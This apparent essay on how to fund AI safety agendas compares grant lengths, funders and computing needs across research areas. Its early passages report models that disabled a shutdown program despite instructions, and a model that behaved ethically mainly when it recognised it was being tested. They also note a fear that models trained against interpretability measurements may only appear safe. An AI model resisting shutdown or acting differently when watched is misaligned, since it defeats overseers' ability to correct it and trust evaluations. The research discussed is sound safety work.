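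These experiments can be cheap. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, describes one in which a model had to solve a series of math problems on a computer. Its instructions warned that asking for the next problem would cause the computer to shut down. Some models disabled the shutdown program, even when explicitly asked to allow the shutdown. The researchers read Gemini 2.5 Pro's written reasoning and suspected that it was treating two instructions as conflicting. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown took priority over everything else, Gemini complied every time.

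Outsiders can judge work like this within weeks by running the same prompts themselves, and a small team can start quickly. Short grants therefore harm this agenda less than any other, provided they fund a team rather than a fixed list of experiments. Redwood Research used general support this way when it changed its agenda in 2023. One or two years of assured pay would be enough for most such teams, because there will be good evidence of whether they are useful well before the money runs out.

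AI companies do much of this research themselves, and Open Philanthropy made it a large part of its 2025 call for proposals. Public funders are a poor match if they take eight months to choose projects, as NSF did in 2023. They could still help by paying the salaries of researchers who choose their experiments later.

### Interpretability

Interpretability researchers have changed their aims more openly than researchers in any other agenda. For years, the most ambitious of them wanted to reverse-engineer neural networks completely. Around the start of December 2025, Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced that it had given up this goal and would now choose problems that matter for safety and use whatever method solved them.

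The main example in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) comes from Anthropic. Anthropic's usual tests had found no misaligned behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5, because the model had become much better at recognising tests and then chose the most ethical action. Researchers there located a pattern of internal activity that went with recognising a test and subtracted it while the model was running, a fairly simple technique called steering. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8 per cent. A more elaborate tool that the field had spent years on did no better than steering.

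That tool was the sparse autoencoder, which separates a network's internal activity into features that people can try to label. Nanda's team worked on it for much of 2024 and mostly measured how accurately it could reconstruct the original activity. Scores on that measure turned out to be a poor guide to whether the tool was useful. For instance, the team had predicted that detectors built from these features would work better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly didn't. The team then cut back this research, though it still recommends the tool for finding things in a model that nobody was looking for.

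The researchers were employees of a large company, so they could change direction without applying for anything, and they kept their skills and most of their methods. An outside team with a three-year grant to improve sparse autoencoders would have had to renegotiate the grant or continue work it no longer believed in.

Despite its security, the team was slow to notice the problem. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* admits to significant tactical errors and much slower progress than the team could have made. One commenter, who had left interpretability out of a list of research priorities in 2021, thought the outcome had been entirely foreseeable. The team now tries to find out within two weeks whether a new direction is working, and drops it if it shows no promise. It suggests that anyone who wants more time should set a new limit and extend only once. A funder could ask a team to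 adopt a similar rule without shortening its grant.

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a reply on the EA Forum, warns that if research has to beat simpler methods on a practical measure, projects will survive because they pass that test, whether or not they help anyone understand the model. Nanda's team concedes that undirected science may produce the most important insights and wants some of the field to continue with it, though its members disagree about how much of the field should.

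Funding for interpretability should follow the same division. Most teams need several years of security and the freedom to change methods, while a smaller group needs the same security without having to show a practical benefit soon. AI companies supply much of the funding for the first group. Investors have also put $150 million into the start-up Goodfire, at a valuation of $1.25 billion. A commenter on *TheManxLoiner's Shortform* feared that this would make interpretability harder overall, because Goodfire plans to train models against its own measurements, and a model trained that way may learn to appear safe on those measurements. Investors are unlikely to fund the second group, so donors and governments will have to.

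### Alignment theory and formal guarantees

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, argues for patience in a comment on the Google DeepMind post. He doubts that anybody can explain in advance how the most important breakthroughs will be useful, and asks readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to do so before they had a theory. He thinks much of the field no longer tries to solve alignment. Others replied that most progress comes from small improvements, and that open-ended curiosity also drove the AI research that created the danger.

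Ngo's argument supports long grants for some theorists, but a funder can't use it to identify which ones. The best arrangement is probably a salary for five years or more, with agreed signs of failure that the theorist can report without penalty.

Formal proof makes part of this work easier to judge. Lean can check a finished proof without an expert reading it, but translating a proof into Lean can be a huge job. According to Epoch AI, an OpenAI model's answer to the Erdős unit distance conjecture took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language and 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because the proof relied on a deep result that was not yet in Lean's library. Once such a result is in the library, others can build on it for decades, so libraries and proof checkers are good candidates for steady public money. ARIA made a similar choice when it moved the largest uncommitted part of Safeguarded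 AI's budget into tools.

Philanthropists are the main funders of pure theory for now. Coefficient Giving's $160 million commitment to Resolution in July 2026 is by far the largest example. *My grantmaking strategy for surviving superintelligence* describes another funder, who will support technical research only if it is ambitious enough that it might apply even to strongly superintelligent systems. Theorists benefit particularly from having several donors with different opinions, because so few people can assess their work. Universities could give more theorists security through permanent posts, but only if hiring committees value the subject.

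### Shared computing and datasets

A shared resource saves every team from buying or building its own. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (August 2026) offered up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, the company's service for adjusting AI models. Researchers can use the credits to study models that anyone can download. The suggested questions include whether training on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model behave badly in general, and whether safeguards survive when someone deliberately trains the model to remove them.

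Credits suit a fluctuating budget well. A company can offer more of them in a good year, and nobody loses a job when they run out. But credits don't cover researchers' living expenses, and the company decides which service researchers use. The Center for AI Safety's *Field Building Projects* lists a computing cluster among the infrastructure the center provides to other researchers. A cluster needs steadier funding than credits do because its operator has to pay staff and replace old machines.

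Datasets need less money but more maintenance. When Epoch AI revised all four tiers of FrontierMath in 2026, it found errors in 42 per cent of the problems. It used AI models to flag suspicious problems and then asked mathematicians to check them. A grant that ended when the dataset was published would not have paid for this work. A good dataset therefore needs a small maintenance budget for as long as people use it, but that money is hard to raise from donors who prefer new projects.

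Governments are well suited to provide a dependable minimum of computing power, as Britain does through its AI Research Resource. Companies and donors can add more when they are able to. Funders can easily count how many people use a cluster or a dataset, but will find it harder to tell whether those people did anything valuable with it.

### Technical standards and incident records

An incident record becomes more useful as it grows, because investigators can compare a new failure with old ones. A technical standard has to last long enough for companies to adopt it. Both suffer if the people responsible have to stop work for six months between grants.

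The investigation of the Hugging Face incident is the closest recent example in AI safety. Redwood, the non-profit that investigated it, depended on a philanthropic grant, as Stan pointed out in September 2026. Redwood had skilled staff ready to work at short notice, which is what flexible funding is supposed to provide. But it could examine the evidence only because OpenAI invited it, whereas air accident investigators don't need an invitation from the airline.

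A permanent public body with a legal right to investigate and a multi-year appropriation would be best placed to keep incident records. It would need some flexibility, because a reporting form designed for chatbot incidents may miss important details of an attack by hundreds of agents. It could bring in specialists from non-profits for particular cases. AISI and CAISI already work on standards but have no legal right to investigate, so for now voluntary investigations by organisations like Redwood are much better than none.

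This judgement is based mostly on how other industries handle accidents. Nobody has compared a publicly funded AI incident record with a privately funded one.

### Training new researchers

Someone who trains a researcher has to guess which skills will still be useful several years later. In *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, Garg treats each project offered to trainees as a bet on which skills those will be. In December 2026, he sorted by research theme the public projects of four fellowship programmes (MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp) to see which themes the field was betting on. He had spent the previous few months applying for short-term research jobs in AI safety, mostly without success.

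A bet on one technique can fail quickly. A student who joined the field in early 2024 to work on sparse autoencoders would have seen a leading team cut back on them before finishing a doctorate, but the team says its skills and research taste transferred well to other problems. The hardest tier of the FrontierMath benchmark also lasted less than a third as long as a four-year doctorate. It therefore makes sense to guarantee a trainee's income and let the research subject change.

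Public money already works well for longer training. Governments fund doctorates, and university rules protect students whose supervisors leave. Non-profits supply most of the shorter training through fellowships, workshops and competitions, which can add a new subject within months. Support is weakest between the two, when a promising fellow has finished a programme but hasn't yet found a job. Six months of salary would often cover that gap, and donors can grant it much faster than governments can.

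### What automated research does to a budget

Epoch AI's work on the Erdős problems shows what one kind of automated research costs. In the official test, GPT-6 Astra had $300 and 72 hours for each problem. It disproved one conjecture for $218 in 15 hours and proved another for $247 in 16 hours. Erdős died in 1996, so both conjectures had been open for at least about 30 years.

Epoch AI then let the model try again with larger budgets, and it solved three more problems. No successful attempt cost more than $1,384, but all the attempts together cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 for each of the five problems solved. Nearly all of the money went on failed attempts, so a team that works like this is doing something close to hits-based giving with its computing budget.

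The time saved was enormous, but people had already done an important part of the work. The mathematician Thomas Bloom had spent years cataloguing Erdős's problems and had picked the 68 he thought most significant. Each had a precise statement and a reliable way to check an answer. Few questions in AI safety have both, and making a question precise can be most of the research.

A simple calculation shows how much this matters. A team of four costs $800,000 a year and takes 12 months to finish a project, with 4 months spent on choosing the question and interpreting the results and 8 on experiments or proofs. If AI makes the second part ten times as fast, the project takes 4.8 months. Salaries for it fall from $800,000 to $320,000, so the team can spend up to $480,000 on computing before the project costs more than it used to. Making the AI faster still would save less than another month. (All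 of these figures are invented.)

AI shortens projects most when someone can state the question exactly and check the answer easily. In other cases, it shifts spending from salaries to computing, but progress still depends on the same few people. Their salaries need to be as secure as before, perhaps more so, because each person now directs a larger budget. Only the computing budget can safely rise and fall with a donor's wealth.

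Some funders have started to plan for AI-automated research. The non-profit Foresight Institute's 2026 call, *AI for Science & Safety Nodes*, typically offers grants of $30,000 to $100,000, along with computing and office space. The institute prefers projects that use AI to automate their work over those that need large teams, and it wants concrete results within one to three years. But its review takes about three months after the deadline, and a team that checks its progress every two weeks could try and abandon several ideas in that time.

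Teams that automate their research with commercial models depend more on the companies that make those models, as ARIA does after its change of plan. A publicly owned computing network that runs downloadable models would be a useful alternative, even if those models are some months behind commercial ones.

### The agendas compared

In the table, E marks an entry that rests on evidence, often just one documented case, and J marks a judgement.

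| Agenda | How long a result lasts | Time to build a team | Computing | Authority or access | Early judgement by outsiders | Funding that fits best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability and danger evaluations | Often about a year (E) | Years (J) | High for danger tests (E) | Unreleased models for danger tests (E) | Easy (E) | Secure teams free to replace tests, with public money for danger tests (J) |
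| Misbehaviour in current models | Until the next model, though methods last longer (E) | Months (J) | Often low (E) | Sometimes unreleased models (J) | Easy, within weeks (E) | Flexible grants of one or two years (J) |
| Interpretability | Varies, with skills outlasting tools (E) | Years (J) | Moderate (J) | Little for downloadable models (J) | Possible with practical tests, which may mislead (E) | Several secure years with freedom to change methods (J) |
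| Alignment theory and formal guarantees | Possibly decades (J) | Years (J) | Low, but rising with automation (E) | None (J) | Hard, except for finished proofs (E) | Five years or more, with agreed signs of failure (J) |
| Shared computing and datasets | About a year for some tests, longer with maintenance (E) | Months to years (J) | High for clusters (J) | None (J) | Easy for use, hard for value (J) | A steady public minimum, with donated extras (J) |
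| Standards and incident records | Years (J) | Years (J) | Low (J) | Legal power to demand evidence (J) | Moderate (J) | A multi-year appropriation (J) |
| Training new researchers | A career for general skills (J) | Years for good supervisors (J) | Low to moderate (J) | None (J) | Slow (J) | Income assured until training ends, with quick grants to cover gaps (J) |
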